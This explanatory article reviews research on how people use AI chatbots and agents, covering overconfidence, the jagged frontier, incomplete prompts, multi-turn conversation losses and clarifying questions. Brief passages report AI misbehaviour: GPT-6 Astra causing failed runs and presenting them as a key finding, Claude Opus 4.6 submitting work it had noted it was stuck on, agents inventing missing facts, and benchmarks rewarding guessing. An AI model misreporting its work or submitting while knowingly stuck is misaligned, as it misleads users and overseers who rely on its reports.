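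Vafa and colleagues found this pattern in the models of the time. When mistakes mattered little, larger models matched people's expectations better. When mistakes were serious, the largest models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short interaction had made people overconfident. The experiment used exam questions and a single example answer, so it can't show how long the overconfidence lasts in someone who uses a model every day.

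The same habit can lead to underuse. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) reviews earlier research in which people tended to decide flatly that a model could or couldn't do something, and early failures led them to underestimate it. A person whose first request goes badly may not try again.

People don't treat AI exactly as they would a person. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew diagrams and made one, three or five errors in ten attempts. The errors were either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded.

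More errors led to lower bids, from an average of 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Whether the errors were on simple diagrams made only a small, non-significant difference to bids, though errors on simple diagrams might be expected to lower them more, since a person who fails at something easy seems unlikely to manage something hard. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an unusual pattern of errors if they can see it clearly, much as they rely on a calculator that can only do arithmetic. The errors in this experiment were all of one visible kind, whereas people using a chatbot for thousands of kinds of task have no such overview of its errors.

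### The jagged frontier

Researchers call the uneven boundary between what AI does well and what it does badly the jagged frontier. The term comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a 2023 paper by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues that reports an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new product, consultants with AI finished 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced better work than those without it. On a business case chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

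Both kinds of task looked like ordinary consulting work, so the consultants had little way to tell them apart. Those tasks are now out of date, because the boundary has since moved a long way. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. In late 2023, experts scored 65 percent and the best model scored 39 percent. Within about a year, the best models had overtaken the experts.

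AI models are still better at some tasks than others. In October 2026, the research organization Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that required judgment.

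Some of the failures were surprising. Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on the first try, so Epoch dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. But the same model produced a cluttered graphic when asked to design one in Epoch's style, even with many examples to follow. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit so low that 22 percent of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch repeated the evaluation with those two models and four others, and none met the employee standard.

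Epoch's test shows which tasks a model can take over completely. But a draft that isn't good enough to send can still help a user if correcting it takes less time than starting from nothing. The 2023 business case gives a more direct warning than Epoch's tasks, because the researchers measured what happened to people's own answers.

### Not using AI where it would help

Many people rarely use AI for work. By late 2025, 21 percent of US workers said that AI did at least some of their work, up from 16 percent a year earlier, according to Pew Research Center figures cited by Margondai and colleagues. These figures don't prove that workers underuse AI, since some of the others may have had no tasks it would improve. OpenAI's comparison of typical and heavy users doesn't prove underuse either, for the same reason.

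Leon Furze (2026) argues in *IYKYK*, an educator's blog post based on work with more than 300 schools, that people may miss helpful uses of AI because their first use tends to settle what they think it is for. A teacher who starts by asking ChatGPT to summarize a document sees it as a summarizing tool and, with only an empty chat box to go on, doesn't think of asking it to analyse a dataset or build a web page.

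Furze also describes usability tests that the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group ran in 2025 on AI features in major products. Most participants didn't expect the features to exist, didn't notice them, and couldn't find them even when told to look. These tests are better evidence than a blogger's impressions of schools, but they covered features inside other products. People who open a chatbot already know it is there but don't know what to ask for.

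Free and older models make underuse worse. As Ethan Mollick points out, most people use free chatbots that run weaker models, and someone who tries a task on one of them may conclude that AI can't do it. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests how much the model can matter. Researchers randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the stronger Fable 5 and gave them up to eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight.

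Everyone in the pilot had some AI and the same task, so the pilot avoided the refusals that spoiled METR's earlier trial. But it can't show how much either model helped compared with no AI, and it covers only one technical task. The difference between the models would probably be much smaller for writing a thank-you note.

### Timing a few tasks

Users can run a small version of METR's trial on their own work. It suits tasks that come up repeatedly and take at least several minutes, such as summarizing meetings or answering one kind of enquiry. The user lists about ten similar tasks in advance, guesses how long each will take with and without AI, and flips a coin to decide whether to use AI for each one. Choosing the tasks before the flip stops the user from saving the easy ones for the AI.

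The clock has to run until the work is ready to use. That includes writing the request, reading the answer, checking the facts and correcting the mistakes. Suppose that meeting summaries take an average of 30 minutes by hand. With AI, the user spends 4 minutes on the request, 2 minutes waiting and 15 minutes checking and correcting, for a total of 21. METR's measure of the effect is the time with AI divided by the time without it, minus one:

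21 / 30 − 1 = −0.30

AI has therefore cut the time by 30 percent. A user who stopped the clock when the draft appeared would have counted only 6 minutes and believed the saving was 80 percent. If the user does something else while the AI works, the waiting time should count only when it holds them up.

The finished work also has to meet the same standard with and without AI. Some of METR's developers said the quality of their code differed depending on whether they used AI, and a faster but worse summary isn't a clear gain. Testing AI on tasks that needed doing anyway helps too. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) distinguishes the gain on old tasks, the gain on new tasks and the gain in value, which can be very different. For example, AI might let someone build a dashboard in an hour instead of two days, but that doesn't save two days if nobody would have built it otherwise.

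Timing ten tasks will show only a large difference. METR's follow-up included more than 800 tasks and still couldn't rule out zero difference, although its developers' tasks varied much more than a set of meeting summaries would. If the times are about the same, the user can reasonably choose the less tiring method.

Users can also catch underuse by trying a task they assume AI can't do on the strongest model they have access to. If the model fails, the task is worth retesting when a new model comes out. Before Epoch's recent tests, one of its researchers tried to automate his own job, and the AI failed every task he gave it.

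## Writing the request

Being a good writer helps less than one might expect in describing a task to an AI. People who write a speech themselves can start with a vague idea and work out what they want to say as they go. When they ask a model to write it, they have to decide much of that before they have any text to react to.

An underspecified request leaves out something the model needs in order to do what the user wants. People constantly make such requests of each other, and *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites linguistics research that treats underspecification as common in human language. These requests usually work because the listener knows the situation or asks about it. A chatbot starts without that knowledge and often answers without asking for it.

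### One request, three gaps

Subramonyam and colleagues divide the gulf of envisioning into a capability gap (what the task should be), an instruction gap (how to instruct the model) and an intentionality gap (what output to expect). *Envisioning* (Subramonyam and Seifert, 2025) swaps the names of the capability and intentionality gaps, so the descriptions are safer to use than the names.

The toast for Taylor's retirement runs into all three. "Write a toast for Taylor" doesn't specify what should go into the toast. The user still has to decide whether to tease Taylor or make people cry, which stories to tell, and whether colleagues would understand one from Taylor's student days. Writers normally make these decisions as they move back and forth between planning, drafting and reviewing. Someone who hands over the writing no longer has that chance to make them. Subramonyam and colleagues compare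 this to explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich without making one. People who know the routine well leave out steps because they rely on doing the task to remind them.

A user who has settled on affectionate teasing with a mention of golf still has to find words that lead the model to that speech. "Make it funny" might produce puns, and "act as an event emcee" will probably produce a different speech from "act as a best friend". Small changes in wording can change a model's output considerably, even when a human listener would treat the phrasings as equivalent. In the Oxford health trial, for example, two people described a brain haemorrhage in similar words and got very different advice.

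The model then returns a polished toast within seconds. A user who hasn't planned the toast has nothing to compare it with, so they can't easily tell whether a better one was possible or what to ask for next. People also tend to fixate on the first solution they see, so they may spend their effort changing one joke when a different speech would have suited Taylor better. Subramonyam and colleagues cite an early study of artists drawing still lifes. Those who handled and rearranged the objects before drawing produced work that experts judged more original, and they had more professional recognition years later. They may have differed from the other artists in other ways too, so exploring the objects may not fully explain these results.

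The three gaps are part of a theory that draws on research on planning, writing and design but includes no estimate of how much each gap harms users' results. Subramonyam and colleagues also accept that a quick request is often sensible. Planning takes effort, and someone who needs only an adequate toast may get one from a five-word request.

### What novices leave out

*Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of how people write prompts, done when GPT-3 was a leading model. The participants, who had no AI expertise, used a prototype tool to design a chatbot. The tool supported systematic testing, but they tried out prompts opportunistically. Models have changed a great deal since then, but the habit seems to have persisted. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) reviews later research and reports that users who have no clear standard of success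 still revise their prompts blindly and lose track of what worked.

Programming courses provide better numbers, because a computer can check whether the AI's code works. *Understanding Student Perceptions, Mistakes, and Debugging Approaches when Solving Natural Language Programming* (Pădurean, Blake and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 2024 study of more than 900 students in an introductory course at the University of Auckland. The students saw examples of what a function (a small piece of a program) should do with various inputs. They had to work out the rule and describe it in plain language to GPT-4o mini, which was not given the examples.

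On the three easier problems, 675 of 920 students wrote at least one first prompt that produced incorrect code. The researchers classified about half of the study's failed first prompts, 1,286 in total, by what was missing. The table shows the results for the easier problems. The return type is the kind of value a function gives back, such as a whole number.

| Missing from the failed first prompt | Count the negative numbers | Add up the even numbers | Find the last zero |
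|---|---|---|---|
| Return type | 94% | 87% | 88% |
| Names of the inputs | 90% | 82% | 82% |
| Adequate description of the inputs | 79% | 74% | 70% |
| Adequate description of the output | 64% | 83% | 89% |
| Adequate explanation of what the function does | 44% | 73% | 80% |
| Name of the function | 33% | 17% | 14% |

Some of these omissions were probably harmless. A model can guess that a count is a whole number, and the automatic tests did not depend on the names of the inputs. The omission in the fifth row is more worrying, because a model can't recover the purpose of a function that nobody has explained. Pădurean and colleagues coded only failed prompts, so the table can't show how often successful prompts left out the same things. The number of omissions had little or no relation to how many messages students later sent.

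The students did not find the work hard. On average they leaned towards agreeing that describing a program was easier than coding it (3.8 on a five-point scale), and 887 of them eventually solved all three easier problems. In a conversation, a poor first prompt often only wastes time, if something reveals the mistake. Automatic tests revealed these students' mistakes, but people who ask for a speech or a holiday plan have no such tests.

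Beginners might fail because they lack the right technical words or because they don't realize how much information a prompt needs to include. Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues tested both explanations in *Substance Beats Style*, a study of students learning to program. They concluded that the content of a prompt mattered more than its vocabulary. Lists of magic phrases are therefore unlikely to help beginners much.

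Teaching people what to include in a request may not be enough either. In November 2026, *Who Is Doing the Thinking?* (Shakiba and Chaffey) analysed 962 prompts from 105 first-year students on a software engineering course at the University of Sydney. The course had taught them to constrain the AI's output with examples, formats and explicit criteria for success. Yet only 5.3 percent of the prompts asked for a component and stated what the wider system required of it. Another 17.9 percent asked for a component without stating those requirements.

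Shakiba and Chaffey suspect that the students lacked knowledge of software more than knowledge of prompting. A student has to know that compatibility is an issue before they can tell the model what a database must be compatible with. The prompts can't confirm this suspicion, because a student who knew the requirements but didn't bother to type them would have written the same prompt.

The 5.3 percent figure is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers judged each prompt by itself, so a requirement the student stated two messages earlier did not count. When both coded the same 261 prompts, they disagreed mainly about this category. The second coder assigned it 29 prompts that the first had classed as exploring alternative designs. If the second coder was right, the true share is nearer 16 percent. The students also chose which conversations to submit.

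The results also suggest that how well people prompt depends on the situation as well as the person. Among the 27 students who submitted most regularly, about two-thirds of the variation in how much of their own thinking they put into prompts was between prompts by the same student. The stage of the project mattered a good deal. A student might explore several designs in one week and paste in the assignment in another.

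### The price of an incomplete request

Students' prompts show what people leave out, and *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such omissions matter in software work. Its 100 tasks are based on jobs from the freelance platform Upwork that each paid at least $4,000. In each task, a coding agent receives an incomplete request and a folder of files. It can then question a second model, which plays the client and has the complete requirements. Once the agent decides it knows enough, it writes the software without further help. It passes the task only if the software passes every test.

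Li and colleagues ran the two cheapest of their nine models under three conditions: no contact with the client, questions to the client, and complete requirements from the start.

| Model | No contact | Questions to the client | Complete requirements | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

The last column compares the gain from asking questions with the gain from having everything at the start. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the sum is:

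(49 − 6) / (75 − 6) = 43 / 69 = 0.62

The model scored 75 percent when it worked alone with the full task. An incomplete request lowered that score by 69 points, and asking questions recovered 43 of them. A quarter of the tasks failed even with complete requirements, so missing information can't explain those failures.

The loss might seem smaller to a real client. The tests run the software in a fixed way and expect particular inputs and outputs, and an agent that never spoke to the client had to guess some of those details. A differently named field can fail an automatic test even though a person might not mind it. The all-or-nothing scoring also magnifies small omissions. Without any contact, GPT-5.6 Luna still met 37.5 percent of the individual requirements, compared with 82.7 percent after asking questions and 93.2 percent when it had all the information.

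All nine models did the version with questions, and their pass rates ranged from 39 to 67 percent. GPT-6 Astra had the highest rate, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 63 percent and Claude Fable 5.1 with 60 percent, but 100 tasks are too few to rank those three with confidence. When the agents stopped asking questions, they had fully drawn out only 34 to 54 percent of the hidden requirements on average, depending on the model. They misstated only 3 to 6 percent of the requirements that the client had fully explained, though they gave incomplete accounts more often. The agents therefore seem to lose more from requirements that never came up than from misunderstandings.

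The simulated client is the least realistic part of the test. GPT-5.6 Luna played the client, and another copy of the model checked each reply before the agent saw it. The checker sent back replies to 561 of 4,418 questions, which turned 46 percent of those replies from wrong to right. Real clients have no such checker and may not know the answer themselves, so real conversations could recover less than 62 percent of the gap.

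In one respect, the simulated client was harder to deal with than a person. It had instructions to answer only what it was asked and to refuse broad requests for the whole specification, whereas a real client might mention unprompted that the program has to work on phones. Li and colleagues also excluded design work that was hard to test objectively, which is probably the kind where clients find it hardest to say in advance what they want.

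### Why "write longer prompts" is an incomplete answer

SWE-Clar supports the common advice to put more information in the prompt, since both models did best when they had all of it. But users can follow that advice only if they know what is missing, and that depends partly on what the model will do by default.

In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle unstated requirements. They compiled 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and writing product descriptions. Each prompt included ten of the requirements for its task, and the researchers measured how often the answers met the stated requirements and how often they met the unstated ones.

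In 41.1 percent of cases, the model met an unstated requirement more than 98 percent of the time. That share was 70.7 percent for requirements about format, but 22.9 percent for conditional requirements, which apply only in some situations, such as a warning about the weather in travel advice.

Even professionals seem to misjudge these defaults and ask for things the models would do anyway. Yang and colleagues took some of their requirements from prompts that developers had published, and the models met 65.2 percent of those requirements without any instruction. Defaults also change without warning. When prompts didn't ask for text that readers could skim, GPT-4o was 48 percent less likely to produce it after an update in August 2024.

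Yang and colleagues consider this a smaller problem for ordinary users than for developers, because a user needs only one satisfactory answer and can try again. That holds for omissions the user notices. Someone who asks for a plan for a week in China can see that it has too many trains, but may not notice that it lacks a visa reminder. The models in this study are old, and newer ones may guess more of what a request leaves out. They still can't guess facts that only the user knows, and GPT-5.6 Luna passed 6 of the 100 software tasks when it had to guess such facts.

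Adding every conceivable requirement creates a different problem, because models follow each one less reliably when there are many. When Yang and colleagues stated requirements one at a time, the models met them 98.7 percent of the time. With 19 in the same prompt, GPT-4o met each one 85.0 percent of the time on average, so a typical answer missed about three. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes this decline as repeatedly replicated, and *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) found a distinct drop in nearly all the models tested once a prompt contained more than 15 constraints. Most of those models followed instructions at the start of a list more reliably, but the Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones, so the best place for the most important instruction depends on the model.

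Long lists of instructions easily go wrong because each added instruction is another chance to fail. If a model follows each instruction 95 percent of the time and its failures are independent, the chance that it follows all ten instructions in a prompt is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, August 2026) tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints per prompt and found that failures were nearly independent. The best model, GPT-5.5, met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six, and 12 of the 15 models did so at three or fewer. Having the model plan its answer first did not help, and having it correct its answer afterwards delayed the drop by only one or two constraints.

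Vasileva's constraints resemble word puzzles. One prompt requires an essay on renewable energy without the letter "e", in exactly three paragraphs, with no word longer than eight letters. Ordinary requests, such as a five-minute toast that mentions golf, are much easier, so users can probably state more than seven requirements before the model starts to drop them. Yang and colleagues' more realistic test also suggests that stating a requirement is usually better than leaving it out. Leaving requirements out lowered compliance by 22.6 percent on average, more than crowding them into one prompt did for GPT-4o.

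Extra words help when they tell the model something it would otherwise get wrong. Yang and colleagues wrote a program that selected which requirements to state and which to leave to the model's defaults. With an older open model, it raised compliance by 3.8 percent on average and shortened the prompts by more than 40 percent. The program chose the requirements by trying different selections and testing the answers automatically. Someone writing a single prompt can't do that and has to guess which details the model needs.

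Users can't put everything they want in the first prompt, because they discover some of it only when they see a draft. Someone may read a joke about Taylor's age and realize they dislike such jokes. The real conversations behind SWE-Clar are consistent with this. When the first request had left out requirements, clients revealed an average of 69 percent of the missing ones in the first quarter of the conversation and the rest later. The records can't show whether a draft prompted the later ones.

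Adding requirements late can also make the result worse. When Li and colleagues let agents ask questions throughout the coding instead of only before it, GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate fell from 49 to 26 percent, and GLM-5.3 Flash's fell from 39 to 13 percent. The researchers suspect that the agents mixed up outdated assumptions with the current requirements. But the simulated client had a complete set of requirements from the start, so the experiment could not show the main benefit of late changes, which is that people can use what they learn from a draft.

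For Taylor's toast, it makes sense to include in the first message what the model can't guess, such as the stories, the audience and any subject to avoid. The model can supply the usual structure of a toast itself. Because people tend to fixate on the first full draft they see, asking for a few contrasting openings before the whole speech may also help, although none of these studies tested that.

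## Working out the request over several turns

When a user's first message is incomplete, models often guess the missing details and answer straight away instead of asking for them. The user can add the details later, but models use them less well when they arrive one at a time than when they are all in a single message.

### The same instruction in pieces

Philippe Laban and colleagues measured this loss in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces that together held the same information. One of the originals is a school maths problem that asks how long Jay needs to have 60 snowballs if he can make 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. The first piece asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later pieces supply the rate, the melting and the target.

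A second model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated the user. It sent the first piece and then revealed at most one more per turn, choosing whichever fitted the conversation. Whenever the model under test offered an answer, a program graded it. The conversation ended when an answer was correct or the pieces ran out. On tasks with a single right answer, the model could make several attempts, and only one had to be correct.

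The researchers compared these conversations with two single-message versions. One was the original instruction, and the other listed all its pieces as bullet points, to check that splitting the instruction hadn't lost anything. They ran each version ten times with 15 models, on six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarizing documents.

When models received the pieces of an instruction together as bullet points, they kept 95.1 percent of their original score on average. When they received the same pieces one at a time, they scored 39 percent lower than with the original instruction. GPT-4.1, for example, got 93.0 percent of database queries right from the original, 86.5 percent from the bullet points and 46.0 percent in conversation. Strong models lost about as large a share of their scores as weak ones. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction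 into only two pieces also lowered scores.

Translation was an exception. The two models tested translated about as well when a document arrived two sentences at a time, probably because a new sentence rarely changes the translation of the earlier ones. The danger is greatest when a late detail changes the whole answer, as in the snowball problem.

### Mostly a loss of reliability

A lower average score can mean that a model has become less able or less consistent. To separate the two, Laban and colleagues used the scores from the ten runs of each instruction. They measured ability by the 90th percentile score and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles.

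Suppose a model always solves nine out of ten problems when it gets each one in a single message, but averages 60 percent in conversation. If it solves six of the problems every time and never solves the others, it has lost ability. If it solves each of the nine in six or seven runs out of ten, it can still do all nine but has become unreliable.

The real results were closer to the unreliable case. Ability fell by 16 percent on average, while unreliability rose by 112 percent. The best and worst conversations about the same instruction scored about 50 points apart. So when a user gets a poor result, the same messages might have worked on another try.

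Turning down the randomness of the replies did not solve the problem. With randomness at its minimum for both GPT-4o and the simulated user, unreliability was still about 30 points in conversation, compared with about 3 for the original instruction. Even a tiny difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

### How an early guess survives

Suppose someone asks how much paint they need for a bedroom. The model assumes 40 square metres of wall, adds 12 for the ceiling and allows for two coats. At 10 square metres per litre, it recommends 10.4 litres. The user replies that the wall area is 30 square metres, and the model revises its answer to 8.4 litres. When the user adds that one coat is enough, the model halves this to 4.2 litres.

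The right answer is 3 litres, because the user wants to paint only the walls. The model used both new facts correctly, but it had included the ceiling in its first reply without being asked to, and nothing the user said later removed it. If the user had started by asking about one coat on 30 square metres of bedroom wall, the model would have had to guess much less.

Laban and colleagues found signs of this pattern in their conversations. On code and maths tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model's first attempt at an answer came in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. Answers also grew longer with each attempt. Even the correct programs from these conversations were 27 percent longer than those written from a single message, which suggests they contained leftovers from earlier attempts.

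Models also made less use of the middle of the conversation. When documents for a summary arrived over eight turns, 20 percent of the final summary's citations were to documents from the last turn, compared with 8 percent for the second and third turns.

These patterns are correlations. A model may answer early in conversations that would have gone badly anyway, so the difference between 30.9 and 64.4 doesn't show how much waiting would help.

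Unlike many real users, the simulated user always supplied all the information eventually, which is one reason Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse. On the other hand, a real user might notice the word "ceiling" in the first reply and object to it.

### Did the model misread the user?

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) offer a rival explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the model can still do the task but misunderstands what the user wants. In the paint example, it takes the user's silence about the ceiling as approval. When a request is vague, the model assumes the user means what a typical user would mean. They argue that a larger model would only get better at guessing what the typical user means.

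They express the idea as a formula:

P(answer | conversation) = Σ P(answer | intention) × P(intention | conversation)

The sum covers everything the user might have meant. The last term is the chance that the model interprets the conversation in a particular way, and the term before it is the chance that it then gives a particular answer. If a model interprets 60 percent of conversations correctly, solves 90 percent of the tasks in those conversations, and never gives a right answer after misinterpreting one, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.6 = 54 percent of the time.

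To test this, Liu and colleagues put another model, which they call a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation so far as one complete request, and the assistant sees only that request. The mediator follows rules that a model wrote after comparing a few failed conversations with complete instructions that had worked. The table shows average scores on four kinds of task from the earlier benchmark.

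| Model | Full instruction | In pieces | In pieces, with the mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9% | 53.6% | 73.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1% | 48.5% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 94.7% | 60.8% | 81.9% |

The mediator recovered about 60 percent of the loss for each model. Simple forgetting doesn't seem to be the main cause of the loss, because a memory system that retrieved facts from earlier turns raised GPT-4o-mini's score only from 53.6 to 56.5 percent.

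However, the experiment doesn't show that misreading is the cause. The assistant never saw the original conversation, so the mediator both clarified the request and removed the assistant's own wrong answers. One of the published rules requires the mediator to use only details from the user and ignore the AI's responses. Laban and colleagues' explanation also predicts that removing those answers would help.

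Liu and colleagues also blame information that users leave out, but the simulated user had supplied everything by the end of these conversations. They further suggest that each person has habits of expression that a general model can't account for. A benchmark with one kind of simulated user can't test that.

The two explanations are compatible, since treating silence as approval can lead a model to keep an early guess. But they suggest different remedies. Liu and colleagues claim that larger models and better training alone can't close the gap, while Laban and colleagues call on developers to make the models more reliable.

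### Training a model to use the whole conversation

A training experiment gives the best evidence on this disagreement. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five open models that are small by current standards, with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They first used example conversations to train the models to hold off answering or ask questions while information was missing, and to answer once they had all of it.

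Each model then learned from its own original version rather than from a stronger model's answers. The original received all the pieces in a single message, while the version in training received them over several turns. Training moved the probabilities that this version gave to each word of the final answer closer to the original's.

On school maths problems, the trained models reached 92 to 100 percent of their original single-message scores when the pieces arrived one at a time. Training raised Llama 3.1 8B's score in this setting from 44.7 to 71.7 percent. The original model scored 71.5 percent with all the pieces in one message. After extra training on at most 201 examples per task, the models also recovered most of the loss on database queries and software commands.

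The models could therefore already solve these problems and mainly needed to learn how to do so in a conversation. This is hard to reconcile with Liu and colleagues' claim that training alone can't close the gap, at least when the user eventually supplies all the facts.

The results also suggest that answering too early is only part of the problem. After learning to wait and ask, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.6 percent, which closed about two-fifths of the gap to its single-message score. The rest of the gain came from the self-teaching, which changed how it answered once it had all the facts. This split is approximate, because the first round of training also left models too reluctant to answer.

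Simply telling a model to wait until the user had stated every necessary value was much less dependable. This instruction raised Phi-4's score from 61.2 to 67.9 percent but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 44.7 to 31.3 percent.

After training, the smallest model's score on single messages with bullet points fell by 7.6 points. The simulated users were also cooperative. In a small check with 20 problems, users first gave false values and corrected them later. The trained Llama 3.1 8B scored 69.5 percent, compared with 71.0 percent when users made no mistakes. The small difference is encouraging, but real users can change their minds in less orderly ways.

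Conversations still cause problems for the leading commercial models, none of which Chen, Wu and Leskovec trained. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) compared single messages with conversations in which users clarified, rejected or revised their requests. Frontier models did worse in the conversations, and the losses could persist or grow as the conversations went on.

The problem isn't universal, though. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before they answer, and at least one model performed nearly as well over several messages as it did with one.

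Having models reason before each reply now seems to help somewhat. The two reasoning models that Laban and colleagues tested in 2025 lost about as much performance over several turns as the other models did. But in *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long conversations, turning on reasoning raised scores by 7 to 14 points in five model families. Reasoning helped least in keeping models from acting too early.

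### Do agents ask the right questions?

A wrong guess matters more when an agent acts on it, for example by ordering the wrong paint. To assess whether agents ask for clarification when they should, researchers measure recall, the share of necessary questions that the agent asks, and precision, the share of the agent's questions that were necessary.

Suppose a task hides five facts, and an agent uncovers four of them by asking 50 questions, of which only four were useful. Its recall is 4/5, or 80 percent, but its precision is 4/50, or 8 percent. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, combine the two in a score called Ask-F1:

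2 × 0.80 × 0.08 / (0.80 + 0.08) = 0.145

The low score of 14.5 percent means that an agent can't do well just by asking about everything.

In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 516 everyday tasks in simulated versions of nine apps, such as Amazon and Spotify. Some requests are ambiguous. For instance, an agent asked to return a shirt may find that the user bought more than one. Other requests are impossible as stated, or need the user's approval because a price has gone up. A simulated user reveals hidden facts only when the agent asks relevant questions.

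Claude Opus 4.7 completed the most tasks, 48.6 percent, and GPT-5.5 completed 41.8 percent. A task counted as completed only if the agent had also asked every necessary question. GPT-5.5 completed 78.1 percent when it received the hidden facts at the start and 12.8 percent when the user refused to reveal anything. Most of its failures therefore came from not getting or not using the user's information, though it would have failed about a fifth of the tasks even with that information.

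On failed tasks, the agents asked only 37 to 40 percent of the necessary questions on average, and more than half of their questions were unnecessary. Some agents asked more questions than others and still did worse. They might notice a gap and invent the missing fact, ask so vaguely that the user couldn't help, or get a useful answer and then forget part of the original request.

HiL-Bench covers 300 programming and database tasks, each with three to five gaps, such as a missing value or two contradictory instructions. The agent can ask a simulated person for help and gets three attempts at each task. The table shows the results for three of the four models tested.

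| Model | Kind of task | Passed with all the facts | Passed when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Programming | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Programming | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
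| GPT-5.4 | Programming | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |

The drops are so steep partly because of the study's design. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and an agent had to fill every gap to pass. If an agent has an independent 60 percent chance of finding each of four gaps, it will find all four only about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴). In ordinary work, a sensible guess will fill many gaps well enough.

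The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 noticed more often but didn't always act on it. In 45 percent of the cases the researchers classed as alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

An agent may find a gap in the request only once it looks at the files, so asking everything at the start isn't a complete solution. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 percent of the gaps when it could explore the database and only 11 percent when it had just the request. But in SWE-Clar, the benchmark based on freelance software jobs, two models did worse when they could keep asking questions while they wrote the code. An agent may do best to look around first and ask before it has built much.

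### Too few questions or too many

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can tell when they need to ask questions. Agents received either a complete description of a software problem or a shortened one missing important details. Unless they were explicitly prompted to interact, they almost never asked anything.

Stronger instructions made some models better at asking questions only when they needed to. When told it could ask if anything was unclear, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask about 44 percent of the incomplete descriptions and asked needlessly about 8 percent of the complete ones. When it was told that asking was critical to success, those figures fell to 18 and 3 percent.

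The same encouragement had different effects on other models. Qwen 3 Coder still never asked questions, while Llama 3.1 70B asked them more than 90 percent of the time even when the description was complete. An instruction that helps one model can therefore lead another to ask unnecessary questions. These models are old, but the newer ones in SWE-Clar also stopped asking before they had fully uncovered many of the hidden requirements.

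The quality of an agent's questions matters more than their number. When Vijayvargiya and colleagues required coding agents to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four per task and Qwen 3 Coder about six, but they got similar amounts of information. Claude read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there, while Qwen asked straight away, including about details that were in the code.

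Even a good question takes the user time to answer. If answering takes a minute, and spotting and fixing a wrong guess takes ten, asking saves time on average only when the guess has more than a 10 percent chance of being wrong. In a thank-you note, a wrong guess is easy to fix, so the model may as well write a draft. Before it places an order that the user can't return, the model should ask even if its guess is almost certainly right.

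A model can also answer and state its assumptions. If the paint estimate had come with a clear note that it included the ceiling, the user could have corrected it without answering any questions first.

### Why training may favour guessing

Most benchmarks supply all the necessary information and score only the result. Trinh and colleagues point out that an agent that makes a lucky guess gets the same score as one that asked to be sure. If a guess is right one time in five and asking a question scores nothing, always guessing gives the highest score.

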